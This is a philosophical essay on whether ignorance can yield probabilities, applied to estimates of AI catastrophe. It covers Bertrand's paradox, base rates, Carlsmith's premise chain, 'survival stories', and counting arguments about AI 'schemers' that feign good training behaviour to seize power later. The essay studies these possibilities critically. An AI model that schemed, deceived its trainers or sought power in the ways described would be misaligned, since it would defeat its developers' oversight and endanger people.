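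Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference can. The same symmetries lead to 1/4 if a dart marks the chord's midpoint, and to 1/3 if two spins of a pointer mark its ends. Drory notes that even critics of Jaynes had generally accepted that the symmetries pick out one solution. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that maximum entropy does no better with the chord and creates a new paradox.

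Too many symmetries can also be a problem. Jaynes admitted in the same 1973 paper that the wine and water puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy every requirement. Norton shows how this happens. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it just as well by 1 − x, which swaps high and low values and leaves 0.5 where it is. If this relabelling makes no difference to our beliefs, half of our credence must lie below 0.5. We could also describe the quantity by 1 − √(2x − x²), which again swaps high and low values but leaves about 0.29 where it is, so half of our credence must also lie below 0.29. Both requirements can hold only if we are certain that x isn't between 0.29 and 0.5, which is absurd for someone who claims to know nothing. Further relabellings of this kind rule out every other value too.

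Symmetry helps somewhat with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe for t years is e⁻ʰᵗ, where h is a constant rate. The rate per century is 100 times the rate per year, so switching between them only changes the units. If units make no difference, the density of the prior must be proportional to 1/h, which gives as much credence to rates between 0.1% and 1% a year as to rates between 1% and 10%. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior of this form for quantities measured on an arbitrary scale.

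Over all positive rates, however, this prior adds up to infinity, so it gives no probabilities until someone chooses a lowest and a highest rate. With limits of one in a million per year and 1 per year, the credence in catastrophe within a century is about 38%. Lowering the bottom limit to one in a billion per year reduces it to 25%. The answer therefore depends on the limits, which have to be justified, though it no longer depends on the choice between years and centuries.

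### Huemer's restriction to what is explanatorily basic

Huemer proposes that we spread credence evenly over whatever comes first in the order of explanation. In this order, causes come before their effects, earlier states before later ones, and the parts of a thing before the whole. For example, someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating "on" and "off" as equally likely would give red a probability of 1/2. Huemer instead applies the principle to the marble, because it determines the state of the lamp. Red and "on" then each get 1/3, which is surely the better answer.

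Huemer applies the same idea to continuous quantities. In his example, Sue drives 100 miles in one to two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the possible times gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took at most an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over average speeds, from 50 to 100 miles an hour, gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, for a fixed distance, Sue's speed causes the length of her trip. This reasoning is open to question, because if Sue had to arrive at noon and drove as fast as she needed to, the time she had available explains her speed.

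The cube factory is a harder case still, because the length of a side doesn't cause the area of a face or the other way round. Smithson says it isn't obvious how Huemer's restriction would apply there. Huemer accepts that his restriction leaves some puzzles unsolved and that the probabilities in those cases may be indeterminate.

People who agree on which level is basic can still disagree about how to divide it. Huemer considers a physical process that always produces either A or B, according to unknown laws. Treating every objective chance of A as equally likely leads to the rule of succession, so after a single A, the probability that the next result is A is 2/3. But he thinks a deterministic law is a different kind of thing from a chance of 100%. If determinism and chance each start with half of the credence, the probability after a single A rises to 83%, which he finds "scarcely believable".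 He then suggests a third alternative, in which no law governs the process and A has a chance of 1/2 each time. If each alternative starts with a third of the credence, the probability is 72%.

Smithson exploits the same gap. The hypothesis that A has had a stable chance until now but will never happen again fits any past run of A's exactly as well as the hypothesis that the chance will stay stable. Someone who starts by giving the two equal credence will put the probability of another A at about 50%, however long the run has been. To avoid this, they need a reason to favour stable chances from the start, and the principle of indifference doesn't supply one.

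Years are parts of centuries, so Huemer's ordering seems to favour the annual prior and its 99% credence in catastrophe. The same reasoning favours months over years and days over months. There is no shortest period at which to stop, and the credence approaches certainty as the periods shrink. A defender would do better to look for the causes of catastrophe, such as how hard advanced AI is to control and how carefully its developers behave, but there is no agreed list of these causes or agreed scale for measuring each one. The restriction works best where we already know what determines what, as with the lamp.

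### Letting evidence choose the partition

The remaining repair is to use evidence to decide which cases to treat as equal. Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives the familiar example of dice, whose physical symmetry justifies treating the six faces equally. Facts about how the cube factory works could settle the choice there too. If a worker sets the side length by spinning a dial that stops anywhere with equal ease, length is the quantity to treat as uniform, whereas volume is the right choice if a similar dial controls how much plastic goes into the mould.

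In 1994 Louis Marinoff used a version of this reply against Bertrand. He argued that "at random" is ambiguous, and that Bertrand had treated several questions as one when each has its own correct answer. Marinoff described seven ways of producing a random chord and allowed that there might be infinitely many. The contradiction disappears once somebody specifies the method.

Van Fraassen had already objected to this move on the grounds that if somebody tells us which quantity to treat as uniform, we no longer need the principle of indifference, which was meant to give an answer when the description was incomplete. Shackel adds that not knowing how someone chose the chord is just more ignorance, which the principle is supposed to handle. Being indifferent between methods doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 36%, but there are infinitely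 many methods and no natural way to spread credence evenly over them, so the same paradox arises for the choice of method. Shackel concluded that Bertrand's problem remained unsolved and that it refutes the principle as a general rule, at least on the standard mathematical theory of probability. In a later book with the same title, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024), he proposed limiting the principle to a narrower domain, using a more general principle about evidence to draw the boundary.

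These objections refute the idea that ignorance by itself yields probabilities. A forecaster with evidence can still use it to choose a partition, but can't call the result neutral. For AI catastrophe, the available evidence doesn't clearly favor one partition. Updating the annual prior on k years without a catastrophe, for example, lowers the credence in a catastrophe during the next century to 100/(k + 101). If the safe years began when AI became a field of research in 1956, k is 70 and the credence is 58%. If they began with GPT-4 in 2023, k is 3 and the credence is 96%. Choosing a starting date requires a judgment about AI itself, namely whether early systems were similar enough to future ones for their harmlessness to be informative.

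### Norton's case against using a probability at all

Norton instead attributes the paradoxes to the assumption that ignorance must be represented by a probability. He considers the principle of indifference itself close to a platitude. In Keynes's example of the countries, Roger White would reject either the judgement that France and Great Britain are symmetric or the judgement that France and the British Isles are. Norton accepts both, so he gives the British Isles the same degree of belief as Great Britain alone. Those two probabilities could be equal only if Ireland had a probability of zero, so Norton's degrees of belief aren't probabilities.

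Norton represents complete ignorance by assigning the same degree of belief to every statement that could be either true or false. He requires that a broader claim never get less belief than a narrower one it includes, but it needn't get more. His main disagreement with White is over whether that is acceptable. Most people feel at least slightly surer that the man lives in the British Isles than that he lives in Great Britain, and if they are right to, they aren't in the state Norton describes.

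Norton acknowledges that it also has a practical drawback, since beliefs of this kind don't add up as probabilities do and Bayes' rule can't update them. Huemer makes a closely related objection to rejecting prior probabilities altogether. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is normally the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. If neither exists beforehand, the result doesn't exist either, and no amount of data could make a scientific theory probable.

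Norton is persuasive about complete ignorance, since no single probability stays the same however the possibilities are divided. But someone who has read anything about AI systems is not completely ignorant, and needs beliefs that can change as they learn more. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) argues that a set of probabilities can represent ignorance within a Bayesian framework, though Norton objects that such sets only imitate beliefs that aren't probabilities.

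## From "nobody knows" to fifty per cent

A well-known argument about AI in March 2023 depended on the choice of partition, though neither side put it that way. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology this new, so AI catastrophe is only one distant possibility among many. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability.

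### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, compared AI to fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. Nobody alive when these arrived had much idea what they would lead to, and Cowen thought that today's optimists and pessimists could predict the effects of AI no better. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He also distrusted the way people argue themselves into alarm. Destroying is easier than creating, he argued, so a story in which everything ends is easier to tell than one in which a complicated society holds together, and people who reason from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on.

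Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, summarized Cowen's argument as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine" (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). That leaves out part of the argument. Cowen supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. He also argued that a long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so refusing AI wouldn't keep things as they were. This argument is about what to do, and could be right even if catastrophe were fairly likely.

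Cowen's agnosticism was still one-sided. In the same post he predicted that the good from the coming changes would "considerably outweigh the bad", which is the kind of forecast he said nobody could make. And even if every specific scenario is unlikely, catastrophe may not be, because it can happen in many ways. If 100 scenarios have a probability of 1% each and 30 of them end in human extinction, the probability of extinction is 30%.

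Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or they may be long dead. With enough imagination, we could list 99 harmless endings, add "the aliens kill all humans" as the hundredth, and put the risk at 1%. With 199 harmless endings, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. Alexander rejected this reasoning because it assumes that the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely.

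The list also divides the harmless endings by the aliens' motives but puts every deadly ending in one entry. The aliens might kill us for our metals, out of fear, by accident or as a religious duty. Someone who listed 100 such deadly endings alongside the 99 harmless ones would put the risk at about 50%.

People have estimated AI risk in a similar way. Dibbu's entry for the Future Fund worldview prize, an AI essay contest, sets an upper bound on the risk by counting rival ways for humanity to die out. Given human-level AI, Dibbu puts the total probability of all the extinction scenarios anyone has listed at 35% or less, and expects 5.8 of the rivals to be at least as probable as misaligned AI. The probability for misaligned AI is then at most 35% ÷ 6.8, or about 5%. This is better than treating all scenarios as equally likely, but the bound depends on the comparisons between scenarios, which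 get harder to defend as the rivals become narrower. Dibbu added a postscript saying that the bound was too low.

### Whether Alexander can keep the 50%

Alexander's example of total uncertainty was the question "are bloxors greeblic?" Like Jevons with his platythliptic coefficient, he chose nonsense words so that nobody could know anything about the answer. But the 50% also comes from a list of possibilities, with only two entries. By the standard he applied to the starship, someone has to show that the entries are equally specific and equally likely. "The aliens kill all humans" and "the aliens don't kill all humans" fall far short of that standard, since the second covers every harmless ending on the longer list.

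Applying the 50% rule to every statement leads to contradictions even with nonsense words, as Keynes showed it does with the colours of a book. If bloxors may also be frimmish, the rule gives 50% each to "greeblic and frimmish" and "greeblic but not frimmish". "Greeblic" must then get 100%, but the rule also gives it 50%. A defender could limit the rule to simple statements, but which statements are simple depends on the vocabulary, since another language might have a single word for "greeblic and frimmish".

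Alexander gave a better argument for 50% in a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He started with a coin, where heads gets 50% whether the coin is fair or has an unknown bias. He then gave "heads" the same 50% for an unknown process whose outcomes someone has sorted into two bins and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails", without telling us which is which. That seems right, because whatever the process is, "heads" could as easily have been the name of the other bin. But "AI catastrophe" isn't an arbitrary label, and swapping it with "no AI catastrophe" changes the question.

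So Alexander can't apply both rules to the starship, or to AI, but his criticism of Cowen requires only that ignorance doesn't support a low number. That holds even if ignorance doesn't support any number. Alexander wrote that anyone with an estimate other than 50% has to "present a specific case", but someone who says 50% has to present one too.

His own estimates were below 50%. In March 2023 he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, a figure he said he had reached after a lot of thought. Earlier that month, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), he had listed the estimates of other people who took the risk seriously, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the later post he gave 20% for extinction before 2100. He still held that someone with zero knowledge should say 50%, but added that nobody is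 in that position, since everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world.

### Two track records, 1% and 93%

That last remark appeals to a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases. AI more capable than humans has no track record, so a forecaster has to use a base rate from other cases. In his reply to Cowen, Alexander gave two, to show how little they settle. Humans have made about 100 major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, which he read as a base rate of about 0%. About a dozen times, a species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. By his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which he read as a base rate of about 100%.

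The rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), gives less extreme figures because it never gives a probability of 0 or 1 from a finite record. If s is the number of catastrophes in n cases, the rule gives 1/102 for the inventions and 13/14 for the successor species. The last column of the table shows how strong further evidence would have to be to move someone from each starting point to Alexander's 33%.

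| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Starting credence | Further evidence needed to reach 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1.0% | about 50 times as probable if catastrophe is coming |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 92.9% | 26 times as probable if it isn't |
| Both classes combined | 112 | 12 | 11.4% | about 4 times as probable if catastrophe is coming |
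| None | 0 | 0 | 50% | twice as probable if it isn't |

The same 33% could therefore come from very alarming or very reassuring evidence. Averaging the first two rows gives 47%, which is close to 50% only because one record contains no catastrophes and the other contains only catastrophes.

Alexander reported that LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class. He concluded that choosing between base rates takes as much argument as any other approach to the question. Some arguments are available, and they count against both classes.

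Unlike advanced AI, none of the inventions could make plans. They are also a biased sample, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. Survivors will always find a record free of extinctions, however dangerous inventions are. The fact that hardly any invention has killed even a tenth of humanity is better evidence, since people would have survived to record that.

An ancestral species can disappear by gradually turning into its successor species, without anyone killing it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses a related argument, that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas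 people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI.

In his later post, Alexander used the inventions only as a rough starting point. He wrote that the rarity of world-destroying technologies suggests a low prior, but that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. Most people would agree with both statements, but neither indicates how far above 1% to go.

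### Who has to prove what

When the two sides can't agree on a base rate, each can claim that its own view is the default. In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), Cowen argued that those who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. Alexander had already objected to treating safety as the default until someone disproves it. Early in the Covid pandemic, he recalled, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, but there was no evidence that it couldn't either, because nobody had yet studied the question.

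Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) think that sceptics of AI catastrophe have had too easy a task, because any detailed story of destruction sounds speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, they ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, and argue that these explanations may turn out to be just as speculative.

A burden of proof makes sense as a rule for decisions. Criminal courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they would do so even if most defendants were guilty. A regulator can likewise make a drug company show that its product is safe without believing that most new drugs are dangerous. But these rules are not reasons to believe that a defendant is innocent or a drug is dangerous. Someone who presumes that AI is safe until proven dangerous has adopted a low prior and needs reasons for it, just as someone who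 presumes the reverse needs reasons for a high one.

### Fifty per cent at every step

Many estimates break catastrophe into steps and give each a probability. This can help, because people often have evidence about a step, such as whether companies will want to build a certain kind of system, even when they have none about the whole. The method goes wrong when someone answers "50–50" at every step because they don't know.

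In a conjunctive chain, catastrophe happens only if every step does. For example, someone has to build a dangerous system, fail to notice the danger, release it and then fail to stop it. In a disjunctive chain, any one of several failures is enough. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* is a disjunctive list of scenarios, all of which humanity must avoid. The table gives the probability of catastrophe when each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, given how the earlier steps went.

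| Number of steps | Catastrophe needs every step | Survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Someone who answers "50–50" to each of six steps ends up nearly certain of survival if all six are required for catastrophe, or nearly certain of catastrophe if all six are required for survival. Either list can sound reasonable, since nearly any disaster or success requires several things to happen.

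The commentator Richard Hanania used a chain of this kind against "doomers", people who think AI will probably kill everyone. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he supposes there are ten independent objections to their view, each with a 20% chance of being correct and each enough to refute it. The probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. He also lists eight possible objections with percentages he says he made up, including 25% for the objection that returns to intelligence diminish so steeply that a superhuman AI would have little advantage over us.

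A pessimist could use the same calculation to argue that ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance, make catastrophe 89% likely. Both versions depend heavily on independence. If the ten objections were either all correct or all mistaken, the probability that at least one was correct would be only 20%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the risk into a chain of premises that must all be true, but argued for the probability he gave each one. His report covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true, and all six premises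 refer to the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power this way are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
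| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for doubting each premise as well as for believing it. For instance, he gave premise 2 only 80% because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans in the relevant sense, might do most of the work. For premise 4, he expected smaller failures to give people some warning first. He rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises.

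By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the inputs can double the result. Six premises at 61% each would give 5%, and six at 68% each would give 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

He also warned that the number of premises could distort the answer, because people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra one tends to lower the final probability. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". A person can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination after the forecaster Nate Silver, in August 2015, had given him a 2% chance by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

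Two other problems can make the answer too low. First, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. The credence given to premise 5 should be that of someone living in a world where AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage. That person would know a great deal that we don't, much of it alarming. Second, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason Carlsmith regarded his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

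He replied to the objection by arguing that using fewer premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do require many steps, and a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%, and reworded it as a case for survival, which gives about 95%. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he already knew the six-premise answer and tried to make the versions consistent.

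Still, the three-premise version shows how weighing evidence differs from being indifferent. Its last premise roughly combines premises 4 to 6 of the six-premise version, and Carlsmith gave it a low probability because so much has to happen for it to be true. An indifferent person would give it 50%, however much it contained. If they gave every premise 50%, they would put the risk at 12.5% using three premises and about 1.6% using six.

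### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

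AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failures before it. "Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include AI merely gaining political control, and the period is a few thousand years, far longer than Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for five imaginary people:

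| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, and thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's figures are hard to defend because each story faces serious obstacles, and they conclude that the risk is at least 5%. To keep the risk at 5% or below, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

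The moderate optimist gives 50% at every step, but so would someone who was simply indifferent. If the 50% reflects indifference, the result depends on the number of stories. Merging the two plateaus into one story doubles the estimated risk to 12.5%. Adding a fifth story at 50% to the original four reduces it to 3.1%, below the 5% that the four stories were supposed to support.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives a serious candidate for a fifth survival story, in which there are many superhuman AI systems and humanity might survive because some of them keep the others in check. More generally, he argues that leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look too high. The survival stories therefore give an upper bound and chains of premises such as Carlsmith's give a lower one, so he recommends using both. This is good advice about the direction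 of the errors, but the bounds hold only if the probabilities that go into them are right. Using both methods together also requires the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, and Carlsmith's figure and the survival stories differ on both.

In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add the fifth story. They described the four stories as one useful way of dividing up possible futures, and did not claim it was the only correct one. They doubted that the overestimate was large, and compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a missing babysitter. The list works because friends seldom stay away for a reason nobody thought of. People know this from experience of many parties, but nobody has yet experienced the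 arrival of extremely powerful AI.

Indifference can also make the risk look too low. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone in a state of "epistemic indifference" the probability of doom is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of safety are related. Suppose someone gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working when considered on its own. The chance that all four fail is 6.25% only if the failures are independent. If all four would fail for the same reason, perhaps because AI advances too fast for anyone to respond, then either all of them work or none do, and the risk is 50%. The formula allows for this by using the probability that each layer works given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who enters 50% each time is assuming that the earlier failures don't make the remaining layers less likely to work.

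## Arguments that count the possible goals of an AI

Some people reach high estimates of AI catastrophe through a counting argument, in which they spread their credence over the goals an AI could have instead of over outcomes or steps. They argue that very few possible goals include any concern for human beings, and that an AI with almost any other goal could pursue it better with more resources and nobody able to switch it off. They conclude that unless something steers the AI towards one of the rare safe goals, it will probably have a goal whose pursuit kills people or takes control away from them. Treating all possible goals as equally likely gives a probability of catastrophe close to 100%, compared with 50% from treating catastrophe and its absence as equally likely.

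In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing that people consider worthwhile. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins can't have evolved because nearly every possible protein is useless. Evolution keeps and modifies proteins that work instead of drawing them at random, and many working proteins closely resemble others.

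Yudkowsky also makes the more modest claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Gyges accepts this as roughly correct. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and inferring which are probable requires either evidence about how people build AI or something like the principle of indifference.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

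Carlsmith examined the argument closely in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which deals with one kind of dangerous AI, the schemer. A schemer performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Training here means stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers, or parameters, in many small steps to improve its score.

Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. The system could do well because it wants coins, something that nearly always comes with coins, or the reward itself. These are all fairly specific goals. But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time could also do well by scheming, collecting coins to survive training and pursue paperclips later. So could one that wants staples or happiness, provided that scheming would serve those goals. According to the "strict" counting argument, training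 will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers than not.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because it seems to assume that training is equally likely to select each individual system. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%. But Bob may have chosen a cuisine first, and if both cuisines are equally likely, the probability is 50%. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class, however many there are.

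Carlsmith does find the "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters. A system might also behave well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because it requires one peculiar goal.

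He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that it persuades him partly because he is deferring to people around him who take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, which he describes as a number from his gut. This estimate applies to a system somewhat better than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and learned long real-world tasks through the standard methods of 2023. It is not a probability of catastrophe, because a schemer could fail to cause one.

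### Belrose and Pope's parallel with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) constructed an argument of the same form with a conclusion known to be false. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that does well on new examples must have learned something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, so by the logic of the strict argument, training should nearly always produce an overfitting network.

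Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has 430,100,829 digits. The training set contained 992 problems. The number of assignments that answer all 992 correctly still has 430,096,562 digits. An assignment chosen at random from these would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, but real networks trained on the task do learn to solve unseen problems.

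Belrose and Pope argue that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, and that ordinary training avoids these functions. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks scored almost perfectly on the training set and no better than chance on the test set, and their parameters were often close to those of networks that ordinary training finds.

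Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They add that even for dice, the principle works only with a suitable choice of outcomes. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on their corners.

Belrose and Pope also consider whether Huemer's restriction of indifference to whatever is explanatorily basic could save the argument about goals while still ruling out the one about overfitting. It could if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that explained all its behaviour, since one could then be indifferent between the slot's possible contents. But they think that talk of goals is only a way of summarising behaviour. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback, aimed at readers who still accept some form of indifference.

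The fallback argument is the less convincing part of their case. It works against the claim that an AI has a separate slot for its goals, which few real systems are likely to have. But people who plan a trip to New York represent the destination, and this helps explain why they buy a ticket. An AI that planned in a similar way could have goals that explain its behaviour without having a slot for them.

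Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't justify a low one, so their figure needs evidence that training disfavours schemers. They argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. This evidence is relevant, but it is hard to see how it could support a figure as low as 0.1%, because a useful language model also has to reverse its answer when the word "not" is added to a question.

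### What Carlsmith and Hubinger replied

In the comments on the essay, Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but didn't think it defeated the hazy argument. Before anyone had tested neural networks, he replied, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight. Finding out that this guess was wrong, because the networks don't overfit, doesn't show that the next such guess will be wrong too. Similarly, if Bob's town has ten cinemas for every golf course and Bob went golfing, we still have little reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

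He also asked what the critics would do without such reasoning. If people know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most would spread their suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the town to make the residents equally likely culprits.

The success of neural networks would be evidence against scheming if schemers shared whatever property makes training avoid overfitted models, but it isn't clear that they do. A schemer that wants paperclips wants them both during training and afterwards, so in one sense its goal generalises perfectly.

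Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had refuted a simpler argument than his. They counted functions, each a complete set of answers, while he counts the programs or parameter settings that produce those functions. Another commenter compared a network to a computer program one megabyte, or 8 million bits, long. If a table of the training examples fills half the program, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2 to the power of 4 million such programs. A rule for addition might need only 1,000 bits, leaving almost all 8 million free and allowing vastly more programs. Most programs that fit the training examples therefore use the rule, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

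This amounts to weighting by simplicity, because each extra bit that a program needs halves the number of ways to fill in the rest. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. The revised argument survives the comparison with overfitting, but it is less clear whether it favours schemers. Since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, a schemer's goal can be very simple. But a capable system needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values whatever its goal is, so *Scheming AIs* estimates that a simpler goal saves little more than the code needed to point to one concept instead of another. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs this advantage.

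Once simplicity sets the weights, the number of goals also matters much less. Almost every possible value for a coin's bias is wrong, but if the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that the bias is close to 60%. Hubinger's version therefore depends on the factual claim that schemers occupy more of the parameter settings that a neural network's training can reach. He acknowledges that the argument rests on many assumptions that could be wrong.

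### Goal spaces as map projections

A 2026 LessWrong post compared choosing a space of goals to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the apparent share of dangerous goals similarly depends on how someone reduces a complicated mind to a point in a simpler space. The post drew on Bertrand's chord paradox to argue that "a random AI", like "a random chord", has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process that produces it.

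One reader objected that almost every reasonable measure of goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless it includes a lot of specific information that favours them. This is a better argument than a count on a single measure, because the choice of partition would hardly matter if all the natural measures gave nearly the same answer.

The objection still depends on which measures are reasonable. The post's author replied that, of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, yet natural selection easily produces legged animals. A reasonable measure for animals has to take natural selection into account, and one for AI has to take training into account. Training supplies the kind of specific information that the objection leaves out, though nobody has shown that it supplies enough.

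### Gallow's agent with random desires

An AI with random goals would not necessarily be dangerous, because an AI indifferent to people might have no reason to harm them. The usual argument that it would be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that survival, resources and a few other things are useful for almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a supporting mathematical result by Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of goals, and prove that in many environments the best strategy for a random goal tends to lead to high-power situations.

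Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds much less convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that her desires are random. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers for different worlds are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to lie a given distance above that average as below it.

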